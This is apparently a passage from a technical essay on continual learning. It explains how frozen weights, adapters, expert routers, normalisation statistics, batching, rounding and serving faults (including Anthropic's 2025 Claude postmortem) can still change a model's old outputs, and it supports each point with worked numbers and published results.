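Hard attention also runs out of free weights on longer sequences of tasks. In *AdaHAT*, Wang, Bo and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on 50 versions of a handwritten-digit task, each with the pixels shuffled differently. Average accuracy under hard attention began to fall steeply at around the eighth task, when almost every weight was in use. On a sequence of 20 such tasks, accuracy on earlier tasks fell by only 0.11 percentage points after the network had learned them. But its accuracy on new tasks was about 30 points lower than that of separate networks, and its average over all 20 tasks was 67.64%.

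The paper's own method, AdaHAT, gives up exact retention by letting training make small changes to weights that belong to earlier tasks. The changes are smaller for weights that many tasks use and larger when free weights are scarce. Average accuracy rose to 79.90%, but accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 14.68 points. A developer who cares only about average accuracy would choose AdaHAT, but one who wants to keep relying on old test reports would have to enlarge the network or stop adding tasks.

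### Weights that are almost frozen

Freezing can also fail in practice with hard attention. Its mask values come from a smooth function so that training can adjust them, and they approach 0 and 1 without always reaching them. A mask value is $\sigma(s\,e)$, where $e$ is a trained number, $s$ is a scaling factor that Serrà and colleagues set to 400 after training, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If $e$ is 0.02, the mask value is $\sigma(8) \approx 0.9997$. A weight between two such units keeps about 0.0003 of its gradient, so it can still change.

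Hard attention protected earlier tasks poorly in a harder test by Wang, Bo and colleagues, who split the 100 image categories of the CIFAR-100 dataset into 20 tasks and trained a larger network, ResNet-18. Accuracy on earlier tasks fell by 45.59 points on average, nearly as much as the 54.00 points lost under ordinary training. Two features of the experiment could explain this. ResNet-18 has normalisation layers, whose statistics can change for all tasks at once. The researchers also used Adam, a training procedure that divides each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. If the mask has shrunk those gradients to a tiny fraction of their size, the division can undo much of the reduction. Serrà and colleagues had used plain gradient descent, which does not include this division.

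A weight can change even when its gradient is exactly zero. Many training programs apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step regardless of its gradient. With a step size of 0.001 and a common decay setting of 0.1, a weight loses one ten-thousandth of its value per step, and only 37% of it is left after 10,000 steps. Momentum, another common feature, keeps moving a weight in the direction of its earlier steps after its gradient has become zero. Wang, Bo and colleagues left weight decay out of their hard-attention runs because it is incompatible with hard attention. The safe course is to exclude frozen weights from the training program's updates altogether, then compare their stored values before and after training.

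### Adapters on a frozen language model

A language model with billions of weights is too large to duplicate for every task, so developers often freeze it and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. In LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, the adapter for a weight matrix $W$ consists of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$. The layer's output on an input $x$ becomes

$$y = Wx + BAx$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. With a rank of 8, $A$ has 8 rows and $B$ has 8 columns, and together they contain 65,536 weights, or 0.4% as many as $W$. Ten adapters would add 4%, and the growth is linear because adapters do not take input from one another.

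The layer computes $Wx$ exactly as before when the adapter is off, but adds $BAx$ to its output for every input, old or new, when the adapter is on. In the two-weight model, $W$ is the row $(1, 1)$. Setting $B = 2$ and $A = (1, 0)$ gives $BA = (2, 0)$, so the model correctly outputs 3 on the new input. If the adapter stays on for the earlier input $(1, 1)$, the output is 4 instead of 2, the same damage that ordinary training did. This is how LoRA could cause heavy forgetting in the experiment by Lin and colleagues.

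Developers sometimes merge an adapter into the model by replacing $W$ with $W + BA$ and deleting $A$ and $B$. The merged model runs faster because it has no extra matrices to multiply. Apart from rounding, it gives the same outputs as the base model with the adapter always on. The small model's weights become $(3, 1)$, and the adapter can no longer be turned off to restore the old output of 2. Old test results for the base model therefore do not apply to the merged one.

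Subtracting $BA$ later may not restore the original weights exactly, because computers round the results of arithmetic. With three significant digits, $0.123 + 1.00$ rounds to 1.12, and subtracting 1.00 leaves 0.12. A developer who may need the old behaviour again should keep a copy of the original weights.

Training one adapter on task after task protects the base model but not the tasks the adapter learned earlier. He, Bai and Yang (2026), in *Exploring the Impact of Parameter Update Magnitude on Forgetting and Generalization*, analyse this arrangement in a linear model. They call it frozen training, although only the shared weights stay fixed and a small task-specific set goes on changing. Their formula for the expected forgetting includes the term

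$$\frac{n_2}{p_2}\,\lVert q_2-q_1\rVert^2$$

where $n_2$ is the number of examples of the new task, $p_2$ is the number of trainable weights (which must be the larger of the two), and $q_1$ and $q_2$ are the ideal values of those weights for the old and new tasks. With 20 examples and 100 trainable weights, the term is one fifth of the squared distance between the two ideals. He and colleagues find that this arrangement forgets less than retraining everything when the tasks are close together, but the forgetting is not zero in general. To get exact retention, a developer has to train a new adapter for each task and leave the old ones alone.

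### Experts trained separately and joined later

Many recent language models use a mixture of experts, in which each layer contains several blocks of weights called experts. A router scores the experts for each token and combines the outputs of the highest-scoring ones. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) uses this structure to let organisations contribute to a shared model without handing over their data. The developers first trained a model with 7 billion weights on public text. To contribute, each data owner freezes a copy of this model, adds one expert beside the original, and uses private data to train the new expert and the row of numbers that the router uses to score it. The developers then put all the experts side by side and stack the rows to form one router.

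Freezing the public model during this training keeps the experts compatible. In a smaller version with four experts, the average score was 46.7 with the frozen public model and 38.8 without it. The full version has 37 billion weights and eight experts, including the public one. Each added expert therefore contributes about 4.3 billion weights, and the model grows linearly, as it does with adapters. The router selects four experts for each token, so each token uses about 20 billion weights, nearly three times as many as in the public model.

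The public model's weights are unchanged, but the layer's output changes because the router combines the public expert's output with a new expert's. If the public expert gives 10 and the new expert gives 5, and the router weights them 0.6 and 0.4, the layer passes on $0.6 \times 10 + 0.4 \times 5 = 8$. As a result, some test scores rose and others fell.

| Model | Five question-answering tests | Two mathematics tests | Average over all tests |
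|---|---|---|---|
| Public model alone | 58.8 | 8.2 | 42.4 |
| Eight experts joined, router not retrained | 53.2 | 52.1 | 51.3 |
| Eight experts joined, router retrained | 59.8 | 48.5 | 52.4 |

Joining the experts lowered the question-answering score by 5.6 points, even though no public weight had changed. Retraining the router on public text raised the score to slightly above its old level. Because this score is an average, it may hide many negative flips, so it supports a claim about average performance but not about identical outputs.

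The developer can return fully to the old model by removing every added expert, because the router then has only one expert to choose and the system computes what the public model computed. When Shi, Bhagia and colleagues removed only the expert trained on news, news writing got worse while other tasks hardly changed. But retraining the router adjusts the rows for all the experts together, so removing one expert afterwards does not restore the version that existed before that expert was added.

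### Memory slots that only some inputs use

Sparse memory fine-tuning, which Lin and colleagues used to reduce the loss of general knowledge to 11%, comes closer to isolating an update than an adapter that is always on. They replace one block in the middle of the model with a table of a million memory slots. For each token, the model makes four lookups and reads the 32 best-matching slots in each. In the fact-learning experiment, each training step changes the contents of at most 500 slots, and everything else stays frozen, including the weights that decide which slots a token reads.

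Lin and colleagues choose the slots by comparing how often the new text uses each one with how often 1,000 batches of ordinary text use it. When they instead trained every slot that the new text used, the model forgot more, because some slots serve general purposes such as grammar.

If an update changes none of the slots the model reads for an input, the output is guaranteed to be exactly the same as before. A developer could record which slots each test question uses and pick out the questions that an update cannot have affected. There may be few such questions, because a question of 20 tokens involves $20 \times 4 \times 32 = 2{,}560$ slot readings, and 1,000 updates of 500 slots each could change up to half the table. The 11% loss shows that the remaining overlap still affects earlier capabilities.

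Most existing models have no such table. In *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026) replaced the main processing blocks in three layers of Qwen-2.5-0.5B, a small public model, with memory tables. This immediately made the model worse, and they had to train the new tables on thousands of general instructions before it could write coherent text again. In their later experiments, updating a few slots at a time preserved mathematical ability better than retraining the whole model did. But results measured on the original Qwen model no longer applied once they removed the three blocks, before the model had learned any new task.

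## Shared components that change a frozen part's output

A network's output depends not only on its weights but also on stored averages, the processing that prepares the input, the chips and software that run the network, and sometimes other users' requests. Freezing the weights guarantees the old output only if none of these changes either. To check, a developer can trace the old output back through everything used to calculate it, until only the user's input and permanently fixed values remain. If an update changes anything found along the way, the output may still stay the same, but the developer has to test for that.

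| What the old output depends on | How an update can change it |
|---|---|
| Normalisation statistics | Running new data through the network in training mode |
| Earlier layers and input processing | Retraining a shared layer, or splitting text into tokens differently |
| Other inputs in the same batch | Attracting new users, or more of them |
| Chips and low-level software | Moving to new hardware or another number format |
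| Serving software | Changing how requests reach the model or how it selects tokens |

A link from a new column into an old one, like the one that raised the old output from 6 to 6.1 in the earlier example, is fairly easy to find because it appears in the network's design. However, network diagrams rarely show the dependencies in this table.

### Batch normalisation

Many image networks contain batch normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between other layers to keep them in a steady range. This usually makes training faster. If $a$ is a unit's activation (the number it passes on), the layer replaces it with

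$$a' = \gamma\,\frac{a-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}+\beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ are the mean and variance of the unit's activations, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training adjusts $\gamma$ and $\beta$ by gradient descent, like other weights.

During training, the layer calculates $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ from the current batch of examples. A deployed model may receive only one input at a time, so it uses running averages collected during training. After each training batch, the software updates the running mean as follows, and treats the variance in the same way:

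$$\mu_{\text{new}} = \mu_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(\mu_{\text{batch}}-\mu_{\text{old}})$$

The number $\eta$ is usually 0.1. No gradient is involved, so freezing every weight does not stop the averages from moving.

Suppose $\gamma$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0 and an old input gives a unit an activation of 1. With a running mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the layer outputs 1. The ReLU that follows replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves the 1 unchanged. The developer then trains on a new task whose activations average 2, with the same variance. Once the running mean reaches 2, the layer outputs $(1-2)/1 = -1$ for the old input, and the ReLU changes this to 0. Later layers no longer receive this unit's signal for that input, although no weight has changed.

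With $\eta$ at 0.1, the running mean passes 1 after only seven batches, and the unit then outputs zero on this input. *Overcoming Recency Bias of Normalization Statistics in Continual Learning* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proves that the old tasks' share of the averages shrinks exponentially when training uses only new data. After 100 batches, that share is $0.9^{100}$, or less than 0.003%.

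### How much harm the averages do

In *Addressing catastrophic forgetting for medical domain expansion*, Gupta, Singh and colleagues (2021) tested a nearly frozen network that sorts mammograms into four categories of breast density. They trained it on images from one type of scanner, froze everything except the batch normalisation layers, and trained those layers on images from another type. When the layers used averages collected from the new images, performance on the old scanner's images fell sharply. When they kept the original averages, performance on those images was significantly better, but some forgetting remained. Training could change only $\gamma$ and $\beta$ in that version, so changes to those two must account for the remaining loss.

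In ordinary retraining, where all the weights change, correcting only the averages shows how much of the damage they caused. Kalb and Beyerer (2023), in *Principles of Forgetting in Domain-Incremental Semantic Segmentation in Adverse Weather Conditions*, did this with a network that labels every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They trained it on daytime images in dry weather, then trained copies of it on images from four harder conditions. They then recalculated the averages from the old and new images together, without changing any weights. Before the update, the network scored 72.0 on the original images, based on how well its labelled regions overlapped the true ones.

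| Condition in the new images | Score on the original images after the update | Same weights, averages recalculated | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 38.8 | 58.2 | 58% |
| Night | 45.9 | 58.6 | 49% |
| Snow | 42.2 | 51.3 | 31% |
| Fog | 44.0 | 49.7 | 20% |

Correcting the averages recovered between a fifth and more than half of the loss, but it required the old images, which a developer may no longer have.

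In *Continual Normalization*, Pham, Liu and Hoi (2022) ran a similar experiment on five shuffled-digit tasks like those in the AdaHAT experiment. Recalculating the averages from all five tasks reduced forgetting from 18.65 to 15.13 points. When the network had also replayed old examples during training, forgetting fell less, from 9.34 to 8.51 points.

Batch normalisation's averages do not always change enough to matter. In *Architecture Matters in Continual Learning*, Mirzadeh, Chaudhry and colleagues (2022) trained a small image network on CIFAR-100 split into 20 tasks. Forgetting was 8.7 points without batch normalisation and 8.1 with it. The averages in the first layer changed little from task to task, perhaps because photographs of different objects have similar overall brightness and contrast. On shuffled digits, where the averages changed much more, adding batch normalisation to a simple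 network raised forgetting from 10.9 to 32.5 points. All the weights were training in both experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the averages, but it suggests that the harm depends on how much the new data differ from the old.

The CIFAR-100 result may also help explain why hard attention failed to protect earlier tasks in the test that split the same dataset into 20 tasks. If the averages barely change on these images, the Adam training procedure is the more likely cause of the failure. This evidence is weak because the networks were different and hard attention activates different units for each task, which can itself shift the averages.

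### Keeping normalisation from changing old outputs

The simplest remedy is to freeze the averages along with $\gamma$ and $\beta$, so that the layer does the same arithmetic on every input. In common training libraries, marking the weights as frozen does not freeze the averages, so the developer must also switch the normalisation layers to evaluation mode. The developer should then compare the stored averages before and after training, as with the weights.

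Freezing the averages can make the new task harder to learn, because the layer still rescales its signals to suit the old task. In the example above, activations that average 2 would keep an average of 2 instead of moving to 0. When Gupta and colleagues let all the layers train, the network did well on the new scanner's mammograms with either set of averages. A network with few trainable weights would be less able to adjust.

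Another remedy is to store separate averages for each task. These take up little space, since a typical image layer with 256 input and 256 output channels has about 590,000 weights but needs only 512 numbers for each set of averages. But the system must know which task an input belongs to. Gupta and colleagues object that keeping separate normalisation values for every hospital defeats the purpose of having one model for all of them. The objection is weaker when the input comes with a label, for example when a mammogram file records which scanner produced it.

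Developers of new networks can avoid the problem by choosing normalisation that uses only the current input. Layer normalisation calculates the mean and variance across all the units in a layer, and group normalisation does so within groups of units. If a layer has two units with activations of 1 and 3, their mean is 2 and their standard deviation is 1, so layer normalisation turns them into −1 and 1 whatever other data the network has processed. Most large language models use a method of this kind, so drifting averages are mainly a problem for image networks.

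These methods can make learning slower. In a test on CIFAR-100 with replay, Pham and colleagues found that replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation reduced forgetting from 9.24 to 7.39 points. But it also reduced average accuracy on each task, measured just after the model learned that task, from 71.56% to 68.03%. Their own method, which applies group normalisation and then batch normalisation, did better on both measures, with 7.29 points of forgetting and 74.27% accuracy. It still keeps running averages in its batch normalisation step, so it can't guarantee unchanged outputs unless the developer freezes those averages.

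Lyu and colleagues try to balance old and new tasks more fairly in the running averages. They warn that even a perfectly balanced average may be out of date, because the weights have changed since the old data passed through the network. A developer who has frozen the weights doesn't have this problem, since the original averages remain correct for the old inputs.

### Earlier layers and input processing

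A frozen layer produces the same output as before only if it receives the same input. Kalb and Beyerer used layer stitching to test what happens when the input changes. They ran one of the original dry-weather images through the first few layers of a retrained network, then passed the result to the remaining layers of the original network. These layers had their old weights and averages, so any drop in the score came from the retrained layers before them.

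After training on snow or fog, the earliest layers produced output so different that the original network could no longer use it. Joining the two networks at a slightly later layer restored part of the score, so the earliest retrained layers had kept useful information, but in a form that did not suit the old layers.

Freezing therefore has to begin at the input, because the old output can still change if the early layers train while the later ones are frozen. Freezing the early layers and giving each task its own later layers avoids this. The researchers also reduced the damage without freezing anything, by pre-training on a large image collection, varying the first task's images during training and changing the normalisation. The loss on the original images after training on rain fell from 33.2 points to 8.0. The remaining loss across the four conditions was between 7.3 and 10.5 points,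 so retesting is still necessary.

Changes to the software that prepares the input have the same effect. Suppose a frozen unit multiplies a pixel's brightness by 2, subtracts 1 and applies a ReLU. A brightness of 0.8 gives 0.6. If the developer starts subtracting 0.5 from every pixel to suit a new camera, the unit receives 0.3 and calculates −0.4, which the ReLU turns into 0.

For a language model, the corresponding software splits text into tokens. A developer who adds chemistry vocabulary might create a single token for "carbonate", which the old software split into "carbon" and "ate". Any old prompt containing the word then gives the model a different input, including a token it has never processed. Editing the standing instructions that a service places before each user's message also changes the input for every old prompt.

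Changes in input processing take little effort to detect. The developer can run the old and new versions on the same material and compare the results without knowing the correct answers. Almost any large collection of text would do, so this check is possible even after the original test data have been deleted. To keep the guarantee, the developer can retain the old processing and use it for old inputs.

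### Other users' requests

Servers process requests from several users together in batches, because this makes better use of the chips. In most networks each request goes through its own calculation, apart from small rounding effects. Some mixture-of-experts models are an exception, because they limit how many tokens each expert can process in one batch. This limit, known as expert capacity, stops a popular expert from delaying the whole batch. Developers typically set it somewhat above an equal share:

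$$\text{capacity} = c \times \frac{\text{tokens in the batch} \times \text{experts chosen per token}}{\text{number of experts}}$$

With 64 tokens, eight experts, one expert per token and $c = 1.25$, each expert can process 10 tokens. If the router sends 14 tokens to the same expert, four of them exceed its capacity. Depending on the design, those four skip the expert or go to another one.

The effect can be far larger than a rounding error. Suppose a token enters the layer with a value of 4, and the expert would add 3 to give 7. If other users' tokens have already filled the expert, this token skips it and the layer passes on 4, even though the user's prompt and the model's weights are the same.

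An update can make this more common without changing the old weights. The Welsh adapter described earlier might attract many new users whose text competes for experts that existing users rely on. Testing one prompt at a time would not reveal the problem, because the experts would have spare capacity.

Developers can avoid the problem by removing the limit, but this makes the time and memory needed for a batch less predictable. They can also apply the limit to each request separately, so that its tokens compete only with one another. If they keep a shared limit, they need to test old prompts alongside a realistic mixture of other requests.

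### Chips and rounding

Batch size also affects the rounding inside a network. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a language model 1,000 times under greedy decoding and got 80 different texts. When the laboratory used its replacement operations, all 1,000 texts were identical. Ordinary processors and Google's TPU chips have the same problem as graphics chips, according to a passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison.

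An update can therefore alter the rounding of old outputs by bringing in more traffic, or by using up memory, which forces the server to form smaller batches. Long answers are especially likely to change. If rounding changes one token choice in 10,000, a 5,000-token answer has a 39% chance of changing somewhere. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, small early differences can change the later working and affect accuracy.

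Operations whose results do not depend on batch size tend to be slower, and most users do not need bit-for-bit identical outputs. If the model's answers already varied with server load before the update, and its rate of correct answers has not changed, the old average score still describes the model fairly. Moving to different chips or a less precise number format calls for more caution because it can change the calculation for every request at once. The developer should treat such a move as an update and test it.

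### Three faults in the software that served Claude

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) reports that users of its Claude language models received worse answers in August and early September 2025. It attributes the problem entirely to faults in the infrastructure that runs the models and mentions no change to their weights. This is the company's own account, but it is unusually specific about what changed.

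| What changed | Effect | Models affected |
|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | Worse answers | Sonnet 4 |
| A faulty setting on servers using TPU chips | Unsuitable tokens, such as Thai characters in English answers | Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 |
| New code for selecting tokens triggered a compiler fault | The most likely token could drop out of consideration | Haiku 3.5, and possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 |

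The misrouting began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread traffic across servers, which sent many more requests to the wrong ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the misrouting affected 16% of requests. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, during this period had at least one message misrouted. Some had many, because the system tended to keep sending a user's follow-up messages to the same server.

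The misrouting violated the assumption that old inputs still reach the old part of the system. The other two faults altered the step that turns the model's calculations into text. If the weights stayed the same, as the account implies, comparing the weight files would not have revealed any of the three faults.

Anthropic's usual evaluations also missed the damage. The company says they were too noisy and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. This is plausible. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, a 500-question test sent through the public service would include about four misrouted questions, and the model might still answer some of them correctly. A test that connected directly to the right servers would include none. The company therefore decided to run quality tests continuously on the systems that serve its users. A developer relying on isolation needs to do the same, because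 a frozen model tested on a separate machine may behave differently in service.

### When correcting one part makes another worse

The compiler fault had gone unnoticed for months. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and added a workaround. Engineers later traced the error to a mismatch in precision. Some operations used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so they could give different results for which token was most likely.

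In August 2025 the engineers corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, which they believed was no longer necessary. Removing it exposed a worse fault in a fast, approximate method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The company then switched to an exact method, which is slightly less efficient. It notes that the exact method may also select slightly different tokens, so a few users may benefit from readjusting their settings.

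The same thing can happen between trained parts of a system. Suppose a car's camera module underestimates every distance by 10%, so it reports 20 metres as 18. A braking module trained on these reports learns to divide them by 0.9 to get the correct distance. If the developer replaces the camera module with one that correctly reports 20 metres, the frozen braking module still divides by 0.9 and gets 22.2 metres, so the car brakes too late. The new camera module does better on its own test and the braking module is unchanged, but the combined system is worse.

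The developer could retrain the braking module, but that would be another update to a tested part. The developer could instead train the new early module to suit the frozen later ones. *Continual Learning via Local Module Composition* (Ostapenko, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2021) takes this approach in networks built from separate modules. Each module calculates a score for how closely an input resembles its training data. When the researchers add a module near the input, they first train it to produce outputs that later modules score as close to their own training data. This makes the parts compatible, although adding a module can still change how much weight its layer gives to the old modules.

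Compatibility can also limit how much an update improves the system. A camera module that matched the old reports perfectly would have to keep the 10% error. A developer who wants accurate distances for a new feature can run both camera modules, with the old one supplying the brakes and the new one supplying the feature. This uses more computing power but leaves the braking module's inputs unchanged. If the developer instead connects the accurate module to the brakes, they have to repeat the braking tests on the complete system.

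## Deciding which part of the model answers

Progressive networks and stored masks keep the old part of a system intact, but they rely on someone identifying the task so that the right column or mask is used. Otherwise, the system has to select one for each input. An update can then change which one it selects, and therefore the answer, even though the old weights stay the same.

*Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) sorts experiments by whether the system receives the task's identity during testing and, if not, whether it has to infer that identity. The usual example splits handwritten digits into five tasks of two digits each (0 and 1, 2 and 3, and so on).

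| Setting | Task identity | Question about a digit from the first task |
|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | Given | Is this a 0 or a 1? |
| Domain-incremental | Not given, and not part of the answer | Is this digit even or odd? |
| Class-incremental | Not given, and the system must infer it | Which of the ten digits is this? |

Isolation suits the task-incremental setting, where each input comes with a task label, such as a mammogram file that records which scanner produced it. A general chatbot gets no such label, because users can type anything. In the domain-incremental setting, the answer doesn't have to name the task, but a system made of isolated parts still has to choose which part to use. *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) cautions that inferring the domain can be difficult and is not always the best way to solve such problems.

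### Good retention, wrong part

Kim, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *A Theoretical Study on Solving Continual Learning*, tested the same methods with and without the task identity. They split the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image collection into five tasks and the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 into 20 tasks.

| Method | CIFAR-10, task given | CIFAR-10, not given | CIFAR-100, task given | CIFAR-100, not given |
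|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard attention | 96.7% | 62.7% | 85.0% | 25.6% |
| Replay of old examples (DER++) | 92.0% | 66.0% | 86.6% | 46.6% |
| Hard attention, trained to detect unfamiliar images | 98.7% | 87.8% | 94.3% | 54.6% |

Hard attention forgets almost nothing in these experiments, yet its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 34 points lower when it isn't told which task an input belongs to. Some of that gap exists because choosing among ten classes is harder than choosing between two. But replay also has to choose among ten classes, and it overtakes hard attention when the task identity is missing. Zero forgetting in the task-incremental setting is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will perform when it has to identify the task itself.

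The 85.0% on CIFAR-100 also suggests that the training set-up, and not the masks, caused hard attention's failure in the AdaHAT comparison.

Kim and colleagues explain the gap by splitting the probability that the model gives to a class into two factors:

$$P(\text{class } j \text{ of task } k) = P(\text{class } j, \text{ if the task is } k)\times P(\text{task } k)$$

Suppose the model gives "cat" a probability of 0.98 when it assumes a photograph belongs to the animal task, and gives that task a probability of 0.80. The probability of "cat" is then $0.98 \times 0.80 = 0.784$. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of this number, so it is the sum of the losses for the two factors, $0.020 + 0.223 = 0.243$. More than nine tenths of the loss comes from identifying the task. Since neither factor can exceed 1, a model can't do well on the whole problem unless it is good at both identifying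 the task and classifying within it.

Before the update there was only one task, so its probability was 1. Adding a second task can lower that probability for every old input. Freezing the old weights preserves only the other factor, the probability of the answer given the task.

The formula assumes that no input belongs to two classes of the same task, or to two different tasks. It also describes a single input, so multiplying average accuracies gives only an estimate. If a system would classify 98 of 100 images correctly when told the task, and sends 80 of the 100 to the right part of the model, the estimate is 78.4 correct answers. The true number is 80 if both classification errors are among the 20 misdirected images, and 78 if neither is.

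### Recognising unfamiliar inputs

Kim and colleagues also prove that identifying the task is closely tied to out-of-distribution detection, or recognising that an input is unlike the training data. If each part can reliably detect inputs from other tasks, the system can find the right part by elimination. Conversely, a system that can identify the task provides such a detector for each part. To test this, they trained hard attention with a method that uses rotated copies of images as examples of unfamiliar input. This raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 62.7% to 87.8% (last row of the table). On CIFAR-100, accuracy was still 40 points lower when the system wasn't told the task.

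According to *Exemplar-Free Continual Transformer with Convolutions* (2023), picking the part with the most confident answer is simple but works badly, because ordinary training makes networks confident even about images unlike any they have trained on. The paper averages each part's predictions over several altered copies of the image, on the theory that a part's answers will vary more when the image is unfamiliar. Lin, Shao and colleagues (2023) argue in *Class Incremental Learning via Likelihood Ratio Based Task Prediction* that standard detectors of unfamiliar images fail to use information available in continual learning, such as which other tasks the model has learned and any examples it has saved.

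Some published methods identify the task from a batch of inputs that all belong to it. This is much easier than identifying it from a single input, but a public service receives mixed requests. Kim and colleagues report that one such method, iTAML, scored only 33.5% on CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks when given one image at a time. A developer who relies on a published score for this kind of method should check how many inputs the system needed for each decision.

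### New classes competing with old ones

Many classifiers use one output layer for all classes and return the class with the highest score. Suppose a frozen network scores a photograph of a cat at 3.0 for "cat" and 1.0 for "dog". The developer adds the class "fox" and trains its output weights on photographs of foxes alone. Nothing in that training keeps the fox score low for cats, so this photograph might score 3.5 for "fox". The two old scores are unchanged, but the system now answers "fox", and the probability of "cat" has dropped from 88% to 36%.

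A developer who compared only the scores for the old classes before and after the update would find no difference. The comparison has to use the final answer, chosen from all the classes now available.

Even if each task has its own output layer, a system that picks the highest score overall still compares scores across tasks. Kim and colleagues note that separately trained parts can produce scores on different scales, so the system may choose one part because its scores tend to be higher. They correct this by multiplying each part's scores by one number and adding another, fitting both numbers on a few saved examples from earlier tasks. In the 20-task test, this raised the accuracy of the best hard-attention system from 54.6% to 58.0%. A developer who had to delete all the old data can't fit the correction this way.

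### Routers that drift

In a mixture of experts, the router chooses among old and new experts for each token. Suppose it uses the two highest-scoring experts, and for a token from an earlier task, expert A scores 2.0 and expert B scores 1.0. If a new expert scores 1.5, it replaces B. B no longer contributes to the answer, even though its weights and score haven't changed.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On Token's Dilemma*, measured the damage in LLaVA, a model with 7 billion weights that answers questions about images. They trained it on eight tasks in turn. For each task, they added new LoRA experts and new rows to the router, and froze all the old ones. Accuracy on each task still fell by an average of 16.67 points from its level just after the model learned that task. This average includes the last task, on which accuracy could not yet have fallen, so the average loss on the seven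 earlier tasks was about 19 points.

The new rows cause this because they train only on new data, and some tokens in that data resemble old ones. Learning to send those tokens to the new experts also attracts similar tokens from old tasks. To prevent this, Zhao and colleagues compare each token's best score among the old experts, $c_{\text{old}}$, with its best score among the new ones, $c_{\text{new}}$:

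$$D = \frac{|c_{\text{new}}-c_{\text{old}}|}{\max(|c_{\text{new}}|,|c_{\text{old}}|)}$$

During training, a token may use the new experts only if $c_{\text{new}}$ is higher and $D$ exceeds a threshold of 20%. With scores of 2.0 and 2.2, $D$ is 9%, so the token goes to the old experts. With scores of 2.0 and 3.0, $D$ is 33%, so it goes to the new ones. Together with two extra penalties in the loss, this rule cut the average fall from 16.67 points to 4.67 and raised final accuracy from 49.68% to 57.03%. But the rule doesn't apply after training, so an old token can still reach a new expert in the deployed model. The rule therefore reduces the drift but doesn't guarantee that any old output stays the same.

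If the experts keep training too, accuracy can fall because the router chooses different experts or because the experts themselves have lost some ability. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SAME*, separated these causes in another eight-task experiment. After each later task, they ran the first task's test inputs through the router, which chose an increasingly different mix of experts. They then froze the experts and retrained only the router on the first task's data. Accuracy still didn't return to its original level, so the experts had also lost some of the ability. A developer who still has the old training data could use the same test to check whether the router alone caused a drop in accuracy.

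Xie and colleagues' remedy for the router relies on the principle, from the two-weight model, that training on one input cannot change the output on another if the two have no overlap. They store a summary of the directions in which earlier inputs varied. They let the router change freely in directions where those inputs hardly varied, and scale its changes in the others. This too only limits the drift, because the old inputs usually have some small component in every direction, and the router can still change in the directions where they varied most.

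Hou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *PASs-MoE*, find that training routers and experts together blurs the division of work between them. *Stable Routing for Mixture-of-Experts in Class-Incremental Learning* (2026) says that most research in this area focuses on building and adding experts and largely neglects the resulting drift. The evidence is thinner for text-only models. *Mechanistic Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models During Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) reports similar drift and argues against freezing the router, saying that this severely limits what the experts can learn. That claim needs independent confirmation, but the trade-off is plausible because a frozen router can't learn which tokens a new expert should handle.

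### Giving each module its own score

Local module composition, a method by Ostapenko and colleagues, pairs each module with a small network trained to reconstruct the module's input from its output. The reconstruction error is low for inputs like those the module trained on and higher for unfamiliar ones. Each layer converts these errors into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to combine its modules' outputs, so no central router has to learn about every task. When every module in a layer has an unusually high error, the system adds a new module. Modules from earlier tasks and their paired networks stay frozen.

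The researchers compared this with two other systems of frozen modules. One uses a controller network to determine how the modules are combined, with either a separate controller for each task or one shared by all tasks. The other stores a path through the modules for each task and, when the task is unknown, uses the path that gives the most confident answer. The table gives final accuracy on five sequences of image tasks.

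| Sequence | Separate controllers, task given | Shared controller | Most confident path | Local module composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First task repeated with less data | 63.6% | 29.5% | 41.9% | 67.2% |
| First task repeated with more data | 61.5% | 20.4% | 43.2% | 62.2% |
| First task repeated with altered images | 65.5% | 24.4% | 32.7% | 68.5% |
| First task repeated with shuffled labels | 64.1% | 30.5% | 37.9% | 55.1% |
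| Unrelated tasks | 62.0% | 19.4% | 35.1% | 63.5% |

The system forgot nothing when each task had its own controller. When the tasks shared one, accuracy on each task fell by 34 to 42 points after the system had learned it, even though the modules were frozen in both cases. This is strong evidence that protecting the modules is not enough to prevent forgetting when the component that selects them keeps training.

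Local module composition didn't need the task identity and still matched or beat the separate controllers on four of the five sequences. The fifth sequence violates the assumption that tasks don't overlap. Its last task uses the same kind of images as its first but labels them differently, so the image alone isn't enough to determine which label the user wants. The system tended to use the first task's output layer for these images and reached 55.1% accuracy, compared with 66.7% when the researchers specified the output layer.

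Here too, outputs can change even when the existing modules' scores stay fixed. If two modules have errors of 1 and 3, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a module with an error of 2 reduces the first module's weight to 0.67, although its own error is still 1. Ostapenko and colleagues also suggest adjusting the weights towards the modules that the rest of the batch uses, assuming that a batch comes from one task. On a shared server, this would make answers depend on other users' requests, much as a limit on expert capacity does.

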